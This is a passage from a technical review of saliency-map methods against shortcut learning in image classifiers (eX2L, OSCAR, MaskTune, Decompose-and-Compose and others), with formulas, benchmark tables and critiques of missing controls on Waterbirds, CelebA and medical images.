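Without pretraining, the method has far fewer useful features to draw on. Mitchell and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Waterbirds, taking gradients with respect to the pixels and letting every layer train. This is the only test on photographs that applies the method as the formula describes it.

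| Method, trained from scratch | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2% | 23.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.7% | 15.7% |
| Environment inference | 51.1% | 45.5% |
| SPARE | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 65.1% | 50.7% |
| UnLearning from Experience | 62.8% | 50.7% |

The second classifier's worst-group accuracy of 50.7% is level with most of the better rival methods, and the best one listed reached only 51.9%. It is also well above that of ERM, whose systematic reliance on the background made it misclassify about three in four images in its worst group. But 50.7% is about what random guessing would give, so the second classifier had not learned to recognise the birds in that group. Fewer than 5,000 training images may not contain enough information to learn a bird's shape from scratch, and penalising the use of the background does not add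 any.

Two further experiments would help to isolate the map's contribution. The first would set $\lambda = 1$ and keep everything else the same, including the pretrained weights and the search over the remaining settings. The difference from the full method would then be due to the explanation loss. The second would keep the loss but replace the first classifier's map with a random one, for example by shuffling its entries. In the last-layer version, a random target would still pull the weights away from the solution that best fits the training labels, and it could limit reliance on the background as ordinary regularisation does. If the shuffled map did as well as the real one, the first classifier would be unnecessary. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, on Teney and colleagues' photographs, a penalty on the size of each classifier's own gradients did as well as one that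 made the classifiers differ. Mitchell and colleagues' tables include neither control for Waterbirds, CelebA or UrbanCars.

The tables also lack a method that penalises gradients, such as Ross and colleagues' squared cosine. For the last-layer version, a natural comparison would be the method in *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues), which penalises gradients inside the network instead of at the pixels. The omission may be partly due to divisions in the research. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that several communities pursue the same goal under different names.

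Mitchell and colleagues produced all the results given here for UnLearning from Experience. An independent team could repeat the last-layer experiments with little compute, since they involve only a linear layer on fixed features, and could run both controls at the same time.

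## A first classifier trained to predict the spurious feature

UnLearning from Experience works only if a classifier trained on the ordinary label relies on the shortcut. Developers who know the spurious feature and have a label for it on every training image don't need that assumption, because they can train a confounder classifier to predict the feature directly. On Waterbirds, this classifier predicts whether the background is water or land, so its saliency map should mark the background.

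*Guide the Learner* (2023) applies an early version of the idea to text. It computes how important each token (a word or part of a word) is to a biased model and to the main model, then takes the cosine similarity of the two sets of scores. If they are similar, it gives the example less influence on the main model's training. In eX2L, Medina and colleagues instead penalise the similarity directly.

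### How eX2L works

The method trains two ResNet-50 networks at once. The second classifier, with parameters $\theta$, predicts the label $y$, and the confounder classifier, with parameters $\phi$, predicts the spurious feature $c$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y;\theta) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, c;\phi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M_\theta, M_\phi)$$

where $M_\theta$ and $M_\phi$ are the two Grad-CAM maps and $S$ measures how similar they are. Each training step runs as follows:

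1. Give the same batch of images to both networks.
2. For each image, take the second classifier's score for the correct label and the confounder classifier's score for the correct background.
3. Compute the Grad-CAM map of each score at the last convolutional block.
4. Rescale each map separately, so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
5. Add the similarity of the maps to the two cross-entropy losses and update both networks.

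Explaining the correct label avoids the ambiguity in UnLearning from Experience about which class a map explains, but the map can miss a spurious feature that the classifier relies on. Suppose the second classifier counts water as evidence for "waterbird". In a picture of a landbird on water, the water counts against the correct label. Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero, so the map leaves out the water and hardly overlaps with the confounder classifier's map, even though the water may be causing a mistake. The penalty therefore acts mainly on pictures whose background agrees with the label.

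Medina and colleagues avoid second derivatives by treating part of the Grad-CAM formula as constant. The map is a sum of activation maps $A^k$ weighted by averaged gradients $\alpha_k$, so before the negative values are dropped its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_k \alpha_k A^k = \sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial\theta} + \sum_k A^k\frac{\partial\alpha_k}{\partial\theta}$$

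Only the second part differentiates a gradient, and they leave it out ("detach" it). In a ResNet-50, $\alpha_k$ is proportional to the last layer's weight for filter $k$, so the penalty can change where and how strongly a filter responds, but not the last layer's weights. If the network has a filter for rippled water, the penalty can weaken the filter's response to water, but only the cross-entropy changes how much that response counts towards "waterbird".

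This saves little time. On Waterbirds, one pass through the training data took 28.5 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ERM. The extra time is about what a second network of the same size would add.

### Measures of similarity

Medina and colleagues tried eleven versions of $S$. Mean absolute error (MAE), mean squared error and its square root add up differences between the maps cell by cell. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Jensen-Shannon distance treat each map as a probability distribution over cells. These six have a minus sign so that a larger difference lowers the loss. Soft intersection-over-union and soft Dice measure overlap. The other three are cosine similarity, the correlation coefficient, and SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. After a first screening, the team kept MAE, cosine similarity, soft Dice, Jensen-Shannon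 distance and SSIM.

Three of the formulas, for maps with $n$ cells, are

$$S_{\text{MAE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |M_{\theta,i} - M_{\phi,i}|, \qquad S_{\cos} = \frac{\sum_i M_{\theta,i}M_{\phi,i}}{\|M_\theta\|\,\|M_\phi\|}, \qquad S_{\text{Dice}} = \frac{2\sum_i M_{\theta,i}M_{\phi,i}}{\sum_i M_{\theta,i} + \sum_i M_{\phi,i}}$$

The penalties are not all lowest for the same map. In an invented two-by-two grid, the top row contains a bird and the bottom row contains water. The confounder classifier's map is 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom. Lower values in the table mean a smaller penalty.

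| Second classifier's map | Top row | Bottom row | MAE | Cosine | Soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water only | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 | −0.125 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| One part of the bird | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole top row | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole top row and some water | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 | −0.875 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Cosine similarity and soft Dice are lowest for any map that doesn't overlap the water. MAE is lowest for the exact complement of the confounder classifier's map, so it rewards covering every cell that the other map leaves out. In this example, MAE is even lower for a map that includes some water than for one that covers only part of the bird, such as the beak. The opposite-map loss of UnLearning from Experience has a similar fault, because its target requires more than ignoring the shortcut.

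### Both classifiers can move

The penalty can fall either because the second classifier stops using the background or because the confounder classifier uses less of it. Medina and colleagues' algorithm updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ with the gradient of the whole loss, so both can happen. A confounder classifier can recognise water from a very small part of a lake, so it could concentrate on a strip along the bottom edge and still have a low cross-entropy. The second classifier could then use the rest of the lake without being penalised.

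In UnLearning from Experience, the explanation loss cannot change the first classifier. Developers could get the same result in eX2L by treating $M_\phi$ as a fixed target or by training the confounder classifier beforehand. Medina and colleagues do not compare these options. They recognise that a small $\lambda_c$ can leave the confounder classifier poorly trained, which would make its map an unreliable guide to the background.

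The confounder classifier may also use the bird, because species and background predict each other equally well in the original Waterbirds training set. If it does, its saliency map will partly cover the bird, and the penalty will discourage the second classifier from using the core feature. This effect is probably small on Waterbirds, where backgrounds are easy to recognise, but it could matter when the spurious feature is harder to recognise than the core feature.

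### Results

Medina and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and the table gives mean worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO, a rival method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the worst group's loss. DANN, another rival method, trains a separate classifier to predict an image's source from the main network's features. It reverses the sign of that classifier's gradient when updating the main network, so that the features become less informative about the source.

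| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one easy | Spawrious, many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.11% | 23.68% | 39.63% | 84.12% | 54.91% |
| DANN | 66.42% | 85.41% | 80.93% | 87.55% | 55.41% |
| GroupDRO | 63.79% | 85.95% | 84.07% | 90.32% | 54.40% |
| eX2L, MAE | 67.63% | 87.45% | 82.59% | 88.05% | 66.31% |
| eX2L, cosine | 66.15% | 85.72% | 84.07% | 87.71% | 64.25% |
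| eX2L, soft Dice | 65.14% | 86.92% | 83.33% | 81.78% | 54.09% |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon distance | 66.88% | 85.10% | 84.07% | 87.74% | 38.02% |
| eX2L, SSIM | 65.87% | 85.10% | 80.93% | 85.96% | 46.10% |

The largest gain is on the hard many-to-many task, where eX2L with MAE leads DANN by 10.9 points. Results vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 8.7 points for eX2L and 9.3 for DANN. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The choice of similarity measure matters more than the choice between eX2L and its rivals. When eX2L used the Jensen-Shannon distance instead of MAE, worst-group accuracy on this task was 38.02%, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

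On Waterbirds, eX2L beats GroupDRO by 1.5 points. On CelebA, the cosine similarity version of eX2L matches GroupDRO, and the MAE version is slightly behind. Medina and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to overlap between the features, since hair and the signs of gender occupy some of the same pixels and a strict cell-by-cell penalty also applies to legitimate use of the hair. Maps of overlapping features can be uninformative. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) shows a face for which the maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" cover the same area, although the two classifiers tend to respond in opposite directions.

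Medina and colleagues also repeated the hard many-to-many task with ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more modern network. Worst-group accuracy was 50.44% for eX2L, 47.66% for GroupDRO and 34.44% for ERM, all lower than with the ResNet-50, and eX2L's lead over GroupDRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8. These figures do not support their conclusion that eX2L benefits more than the other methods from a better architecture.

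The comparison with ERM on Waterbirds is even less informative. Medina and colleagues describe two training environments, in which 58% and 76% of the waterbirds are on water, compared with 95% in the original dataset. The weaker correlation should make the task easier, yet ERM did far worse than in earlier work, and its score had a standard deviation of 21 points.

### Balanced sampling without the map

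ERM also differs from eX2L in its training batches, which followed the proportions of the dataset. For eX2L and GroupDRO, Medina and colleagues drew from every group equally often. Half the pictures of water in these batches show a waterbird and half show a landbird, so the background no longer predicts the label, and a classifier is much less likely to rely on it even without a saliency map.

During the first screening they tried every similarity measure with both kinds of sampling. These are the validation worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for the five measures they kept:

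| Similarity measure | Random sampling | Group-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 18.05% | 85.71% |
| MAE | 53.38% | 85.71% |
| Soft Dice | 40.60% | 84.96% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 25.70% | 82.71% |
| SSIM | 17.99% | 81.55% |

With cosine similarity and random sampling, the classifier trained with the penalty did about as badly as ERM. Changing the sampling added 67.7 points. Without balancing, the MAE version did better than the cosine version, so the MAE penalty may have had some effect of its own, but ERM's results varied too much between seeds to be sure.

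Coloured MNIST suggests the same explanation, since the second classifier's map has no separate region to move to in its images. With balanced sampling, the MAE version still reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.63%, not far below the 75% that digit shape allows. That limit exists because a quarter of the labels in this version of the dataset are deliberately wrong. With random sampling, the MAE version's validation score was 5.38%. Separating the maps is unlikely to explain that difference.

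As with UnLearning from Experience, the direct test would be to remove only the explanation loss, here by setting $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ to 0 and keeping the balanced batches. Medina and colleagues do not report such a run. The GroupDRO runs come closest, since they used the same sampling, but GroupDRO also changes the weight of each group's loss. The missing run would also settle whether the penalty affected training at all. Most of the paper describes detaching only the gradients inside Grad-CAM, but one sentence describes detaching the maps themselves. If the maps were detached, the penalty could not train either network, and the reported results would be those of balanced sampling alone.

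Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested balancing by itself in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary cross-entropy on group-balanced batches, with five runs per result. Worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, nearly the same as the best eX2L results of 87.45% and 84.07%. Discarding images until every group was the size of the smallest gave slightly higher accuracy, 89.1% and 85.6%, although it left only 224 training images on Waterbirds. The group proportions and hyperparameter search differ from those of Medina and colleagues, so the match could be a coincidence. But anyone with the labels that eX2L requires can also balance the batches, which takes half the computing time of eX2L.

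Rebalancing may not be the best use of these labels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing alone with rebalancing plus another method, a comparison that eX2L lacks. One of the added methods was an adversarial confounder classifier like the one in DANN. Others split the network's features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the confounder, and penalised any statistical dependence between them. The best models combined rebalancing with such a method and were more robust than with rebalancing alone. None of the methods used a saliency map, so the study did not test whether a map penalty would add anything.

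Medina and colleagues also measured the distance between the network's features for pictures with water and those for pictures with land on Waterbirds. It was 20.24 for eX2L, 128.38 for GroupDRO and 143.89 for ERM, so the features of eX2L's second classifier contain less information about the background. But GroupDRO had almost the same worst-group accuracy as eX2L with more than six times the distance, because a network can represent the background without using it to classify the bird.

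### Comparing the maps of three models

A confounder classifier can also help to check an existing model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a procedure for spurious features that people cannot easily see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. A doctor would have trouble recognising this from a single saliency map.

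OSCAR compares three models. The first is the model under audit. The second performs the same task but learns from data in which the label and the sensitive attribute, such as sex, are roughly unrelated. The third is a confounder classifier that predicts the attribute, trained on the same balanced data. The comparison has four steps:

1. Compute each model's saliency map, by default with Grad-CAM, for every test image.
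2. Divide the images into regions, using a grid, areas that follow the edges in the images, or an anatomical atlas.
3. Average the map within each region and rank the regions of each image by importance.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one profile per model.

Ranks remove differences in scale between the models' maps, and the median reduces noise from individual images. The method requires roughly aligned images, since region 12 must show the same part of the body in every picture.

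A plain correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the confounder classifier would be misleading. All three models may ignore the dark edges of an X-ray, which makes any two profiles similar. Achara and colleagues therefore use a partial correlation. They predict both profiles from the balanced model's profile by linear regression and correlate what is left over. If $r_{AC}$, $r_{AB}$ and $r_{CB}$ are the plain correlations between the audited model $A$, the confounder classifier $C$ and the balanced model $B$, this is the same as

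$$\rho = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{CB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{CB}^2)}}$$

With invented values of $r_{AC} = 0.6$, $r_{AB} = 0.9$ and $r_{CB} = 0.65$, the partial correlation is only 0.05, because the balanced model accounts for nearly all of the similarity. With $r_{AC} = 0.8$, $r_{AB} = 0.5$ and $r_{CB} = 0.3$, the partial correlation is 0.79, so the audited model probably uses some of the same evidence as the confounder classifier.

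Achara and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately biased. One learned to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, from 10,000 chest X-rays in the CheXpert collection. Nearly all the patients with an effusion were female and nearly all those without were male, with only 25 exceptions in each group. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 when the image network used for this task was a ResNet-50, and 0.76 to 0.80 when it was an InceptionV3. It was 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the spurious feature.

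Achara and colleagues then added exceptions to the training data, up to 2,000 of each kind for the X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell towards zero, as it should if it measures reliance on the shortcut. The plain correlation hardly changed on the X-rays. On CelebA, where the attribute was gender, the partial correlation became negative, which they interpret as a sign that the spurious feature is confined to particular parts of the image. On the X-rays, the contributing regions were scattered.

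The audit also shows why finding information about sex in a model's features is weak evidence that the model uses sex as a shortcut. Achara and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict sex from the ResNet-50's features for the X-rays. Its AUC was 0.924 for the biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one, although the balanced model did much better on its worst group. This is a reason to be cautious about the feature distances that Medina and colleagues report.

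OSCAR's correlations are still indirect evidence. Two models can rank regions similarly while responding to different features within them, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced model may have shortcuts of its own.

### Correction without retraining

Achara and colleagues used OSCAR's output to correct the audited models, although OSCAR does not train a second classifier. The partial correlation is a sum with one term per region, so it yields a map of the regions that contribute most. They computed one map for the audited model's similarity to the confounder classifier and another for its similarity to the balanced model, then subtracted the second from the first. In the resulting map, $W$, positive values mark regions associated with the shortcut and negative values mark regions associated with the task.

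Achara and colleagues then replaced the network's plain average over the positions of its last activation maps with a weighted one, in which position $i$ has the weight

$$a_i = 1 - s_i W_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } W_i < 0\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

after scaling $W$ so that its largest absolute value is 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a position with $W_i = 0.8$ has a weight of 0.6. With $\beta = 2$ its weight is −0.6, so the network counts the evidence there in reverse. As a control, they moved the values of $W$ to distant positions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

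| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Corrected | Values moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.79% | 74.80% | 21.14% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.19% | 37.99% | 27.07% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.87% | 30.25% | 21.20% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.62% | 33.36% | 26.10% |

The 54-point gain on CelebA with a ResNet-50 disappears when the map marks the wrong places, which indicates that the location of the shortcut contained useful information. eX2L lacks this kind of control. The correction did little or nothing on the X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because fluid can collect in different places, so no single map fits every patient. They did not try the correction on the brain scans.

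They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by dividing the test set into four parts, searching on three and measuring accuracy on the fourth. The search therefore used images with known groups from the same balanced distribution as the final test. A hospital might not have such images. A developer who can run OSCAR already has the balanced model, which had a much higher worst-group accuracy than the audited model had before correction. Repairing the audited model makes most sense when balancing would mean discarding much of the training data.

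## Masking and recombining images with the map

Developers can also use a saliency map to decide which parts of the training images to hide or replace. Hiding low-scoring regions has the opposite effect on a classifier from hiding high-scoring ones.

### Hiding the least salient features

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, hide the features with the smallest gradients. Their aim was clearer explanations, since the input gradients of ordinary networks are noisy. They use a single network, which supplies its own maps as it trains. Each training step runs as follows:

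1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every input feature.
2. Replace the $k$ features with the smallest gradients by random values, which gives a masked input $\tilde{X}$.
3. Run the network on both $X$ and $\tilde{X}$.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(X), y) + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both inputs and grows as the probabilities differ more. Setting $\lambda = 1$ worked in all the paper's experiments, while $k$ depends on how much of an input is uninformative. For text, the method replaces a word with a small gradient with the preceding word that has a large one. The paper's notation sorts the raw gradients, but its discussion treats strongly negative gradients as informative,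 so the ranking should ignore the sign.

Saliency-guided training uses the gradients only to choose which features to replace, so it needs no second derivatives. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it still took 3.3 times as long as ordinary training, with 124 epochs of about 75 seconds compared with 118 epochs of about 24 seconds.

Saliency-guided training made the maps more concentrated. On MNIST, deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy faster than it did after ordinary training, for every type of map tested. On film reviews, deleting the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042 after ordinary training. The gains were much smaller on a fact-checking dataset. On artificial time series, a convolutional network's maps located the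 informative values more precisely, but a transformer's maps mostly became less precise.

None of these tests measured accuracy on data where a spurious correlation no longer held. The features with small gradients, which Ismail and colleagues call irrelevant, are irrelevant only to the network's current output. If the network uses the lake to identify waterbirds, the bird's pixels may have the smallest gradients.

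### One picture masked both ways

The opposite approach is to hide the most salient region and keep the label, so that the classifier has to use other evidence. An invented picture of a waterbird on a lake shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence for "waterbird" and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and that a hidden region contributes nothing. One classifier gets 3 from the water and 1 from the bird, and another gets the reverse. Both give the full picture a total of 4, which is a probability of 98%.

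| Classifier relies mainly on | Region hidden | Still visible | Probability of "waterbird" | Training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Least salient | Water | 95% | Less use of the bird |
| Water | Most salient | Bird | 73% | More use of the bird |
| Bird | Least salient | Bird | 95% | Less use of the water |
| Bird | Most salient | Water | 73% | More use of the water |

In the first row, the divergence between the two outputs is about 0.012, and it would fall to zero if the classifier stopped using the bird. Saliency-guided training therefore tends to preserve the shortcut here, but the effect is weak. The classifier may still learn to rely on the bird, because doing so lowers the cross-entropy on waterbirds pictured on land. In the second row, the cross-entropy rises from 0.018 on the full picture to 0.31 on the masked one, and the classifier can lower it by learning more about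 the bird.

For the classifier that already relies on the bird, the first kind of masking helps and the second does harm.

### Adversarial erasing

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, hid the most salient regions for a different purpose, which was to outline whole objects using only image labels. A classifier's map of a dog often covers just the head, so they erased the head and trained the classifier again, which led it to use the body.

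Each round trains a classifier, computes a class activation map (a forerunner of Grad-CAM) for every training image, and replaces the pixels in the top 20% of the map with the mean colour of the training set. The next round trains on the erased images. The procedure resembles find-another-explanation, except that it removes the evidence instead of penalising its use.

They then combined the erased regions into object outlines and used these to train a segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel. The score below is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over 21 categories.

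| Round | Final training loss of the classifier | Segmentation score using all rounds so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.05 | 44.9% |
| 2 | about 0.08 | 49.5% |
| 3 | about 0.10 | 50.9% |
| 4 | about 0.15 | 48.8% |

By the fourth round, little of the object remained in some pictures, so the classifier had to recognise it from its surroundings. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only three rounds. The fourth round is a real example of the last row in the waterbird table, where erasing core evidence teaches a classifier to rely on context.

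The best stopping point also varied by category. The score for cats peaked after two rounds, while that for cars was still rising after four. A fixed number of rounds can therefore remove too much from one class and too little from another. The rising training loss is a useful warning that evidence has run out, but it doesn't show whether that evidence was core or spurious.

### MaskTune

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea against shortcuts. It trains a first classifier fully with ERM, masks the image regions most salient to that classifier once, and then trains the same network on the masked images for one more epoch to produce the second classifier. This epoch uses a low learning rate, because a higher rate or more epochs made the network forget what it had learned from the full images.

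The maps come from xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and explain the class the first classifier considers most probable, even if it is wrong. For image $i$, MaskTune hides every cell of the map whose score exceeds

$$\tau_i = \mu_i + 2\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that map. Thresholds of $\mu_i$ and $\mu_i + \sigma_i$ removed too much of the picture, and $\mu_i + 3\sigma_i$ removed very little.

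This rule can mask at most one fifth of the map, because by Cantelli's inequality at most $1/(1+2^2)$ of the values in any list can lie two standard deviations or more above the mean. In a map of 100 cells where the lake scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a lake of 10 cells gives a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.7, so MaskTune hides the whole lake. A lake of 30 cells raises the threshold to about 1.22, so MaskTune hides nothing. Real maps are less uniform, so MaskTune will usually hide the highest-scoring part of a large background and leave the rest.

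The rule works better on a small shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues divided MNIST into digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, then put a blue square in the corner of 99% of the images in the first class and 1% in the second. In the hardest test set, every image in the second class had the square and none in the first did. MaskTune scored 98.3% on this set. Accuracy was 59.1% when they instead masked randomly chosen squares of varying size, so the position of the mask mattered.

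When the images contained two coloured patches as shortcuts, one round of masking gave only 24.7% accuracy on the biased test. A second round that kept the first masks and added new ones raised it to 97.0%. When each round started from the unmasked images, accuracy never exceeded 31%, presumably because hiding one patch always left the other visible.

The results on photographs are more modest. On CelebA, MaskTune reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% without group labels in either training or validation, compared with 47.2% for ERM and 55.0% for DivDis, the next-best method under the same restriction. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with group labels on the validation set but 40.6% without them.

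Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first corrected the Waterbirds dataset, because some backgrounds already contained other birds and some landbirds were labelled "waterbird". On the corrected version, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with ERM, 86.4% with MaskTune, and 89.3% when training minimised the worst group's loss. Masking therefore added 5.6 points, much less than the difference of about 21 points between this ERM score and the 60.0% from Sagawa and colleagues. Some of the failures that others attributed to the background may have come from faulty images and labels, although the two ERM runs may also differ in other ways.

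On ImageNet, where a developer may not know whether a harmful shortcut exists, MaskTune reduced overall accuracy only from 78.9% to 78.2%. Accuracy on some classes rose sharply, for example from 25% to 80% for "projectile, missile", so other classes must have lost more in total than these gained.

MaskTune aims to make the classifier use more features, which can still include the original shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that if training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, the model trained on masked images is at least as complex as the original, but a more complex model doesn't necessarily use the bird.

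### Abstaining when the two classifiers disagree

After training, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to each class and accept an answer only if the product exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. They choose $\gamma$ on a validation set to give the desired coverage, the share of images that receive an answer.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5. For a waterbird on water, the first classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.9, so the product is 0.86 and the system answers. For a waterbird on land, the first gives "waterbird" 0.1 and the second gives it 0.8. The products are 0.08 for "waterbird" and 0.18 for "landbird", so the system abstains and a person can decide.

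This use doesn't require knowing which classifier relies on the bird. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that, for linear models with more features than training examples, the two models agree on a new example exactly when the masked feature has the same relation to the other features as it did in training. The theorem covers one masked feature and noiseless data, so it provides only an intuition for deep networks.

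On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 8.96% with an answer for every image to 4.74% at 90% coverage and 2.13% at 80%. The best rival had a similar error rate at 90% coverage, 4.67%. None of the three datasets in this test (CIFAR-10, house numbers, and cats and dogs) had a deliberately planted shortcut. The results therefore show that the product is a good general measure of confidence, but not whether it detects when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

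### Recombining parts of different pictures

MaskTune assumes that the most salient region of an image is spurious. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini et al., 2024) tested this assumption on two datasets. On Waterbirds, an ERM classifier gave bird pixels higher average scores than background pixels. Dominoes pairs a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time, and there the digit scored higher than the photograph. Both tendencies were strongest in images with low loss.

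This seems to conflict with Mitchell and colleagues, whose ERM maps mostly highlighted the background in Waterbirds. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the measure. If the bird covers 20% of a picture with an average score of 0.5 and the background covers 80% with an average of 0.2, the bird has the higher average but the background has the larger total, 0.16 compared with 0.10. Masking depends most on the highest scores, which in this example would probably be on the bird.

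Decompose-and-Compose uses the map to divide each image in two, without deciding in advance which part is the core feature:

1. Select the training images with the lowest loss, since the classifier's evidence for the correct label is clearest there.
2. For each one, hide more and more of the lowest-scoring pixels, in steps of 20% of the image, and record the loss.
3. Find the point where the loss begins to rise steeply. The pixels still visible there form the predictive part, and the mask $m$ is 1 on them and 0 elsewhere.
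4. Combine each image $x_i$ with an image $x_j$ from another class:

$$\hat{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j\,b$$

5. Give the new picture the label of $x_i$, and retrain the last layer on both the original and the combined pictures.

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the map marks the birds, the first term keeps the waterbird from $x_i$ and the second adds the land from $x_j$. The third fills the gap left by the landbird with the average colour $b$. Most low-loss images have the usual background, so the result is typically a waterbird on land, which is rare in the training data.

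If the map marks the background instead, developers invert both masks before combining the images. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues run the method both ways and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* gives those accuracies:

| Part treated as core | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring part | 88.4% | 84.6% | 79% | 19.6% |
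| Remaining part | 22.6% | 83.9% | 45% | 89.2% |

MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with objects and backgrounds such as sofas and bicycles, and its test backgrounds do not appear in training. The wrong choice fails badly on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds, it would put a landbird on water and label the picture "waterbird", which directly teaches the classifier the shortcut. The validation set's group labels therefore provide information that the map lacks, which is consistent with the proof by Lin and colleagues.

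Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies on the test sets. Balanced last-layer retraining uses group labels from the validation images during training itself.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 41.7% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 65.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% | not given |
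| Balanced last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 89.2% |

The MaskTune and ERM scores for Waterbirds may come from different images, so comparing them requires caution. MaskTune's mean and standard deviation are identical to those that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported on their corrected dataset, where ERM scored 80.8%, but the ERM score listed here is 70.8%.

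On Dominoes, MaskTune did worse than ERM even though the classifier relies on the digit, which is the situation MaskTune is designed for. Its threshold may be responsible, because it limits the mask to at most a fifth of the map. The digit's picture is a large part of each image, so enough of the digit may remain visible to identify it.

CelebA is difficult for Decompose-and-Compose because the map does not cover all the hair, so both parts of the divided image contain some of it. The hair also has its own spurious features. In the dataset's annotations, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and moving the hair to another face cannot break that correlation.

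### Counterfactual backgrounds

People can also mark the object themselves, which removes the uncertainty about what the map shows. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used human annotations of the object to make two kinds of picture. In a factual picture, they keep the object and its label but change the background. In a counterfactual picture, they remove the object, keep the background, and train the classifier not to give the original label $y$:

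$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}} = -\log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{CF}})\big)$$

This loss is 2.3 if the classifier still gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 after the bird is removed, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

When MaskTune's first classifier relies on the bird, masking can remove the bird and leave an empty lake, nearly the same picture that Chang and colleagues use. MaskTune labels this picture "waterbird", which can teach the classifier to rely on the background. Chang and colleagues discourage that shortcut by training the classifier to predict anything but "waterbird".

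The method was tested on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. It has test sets that replace a photograph's background with one from the same class, a random other class, or the next class in the list.

| Training | Original pictures | Same class | Random class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
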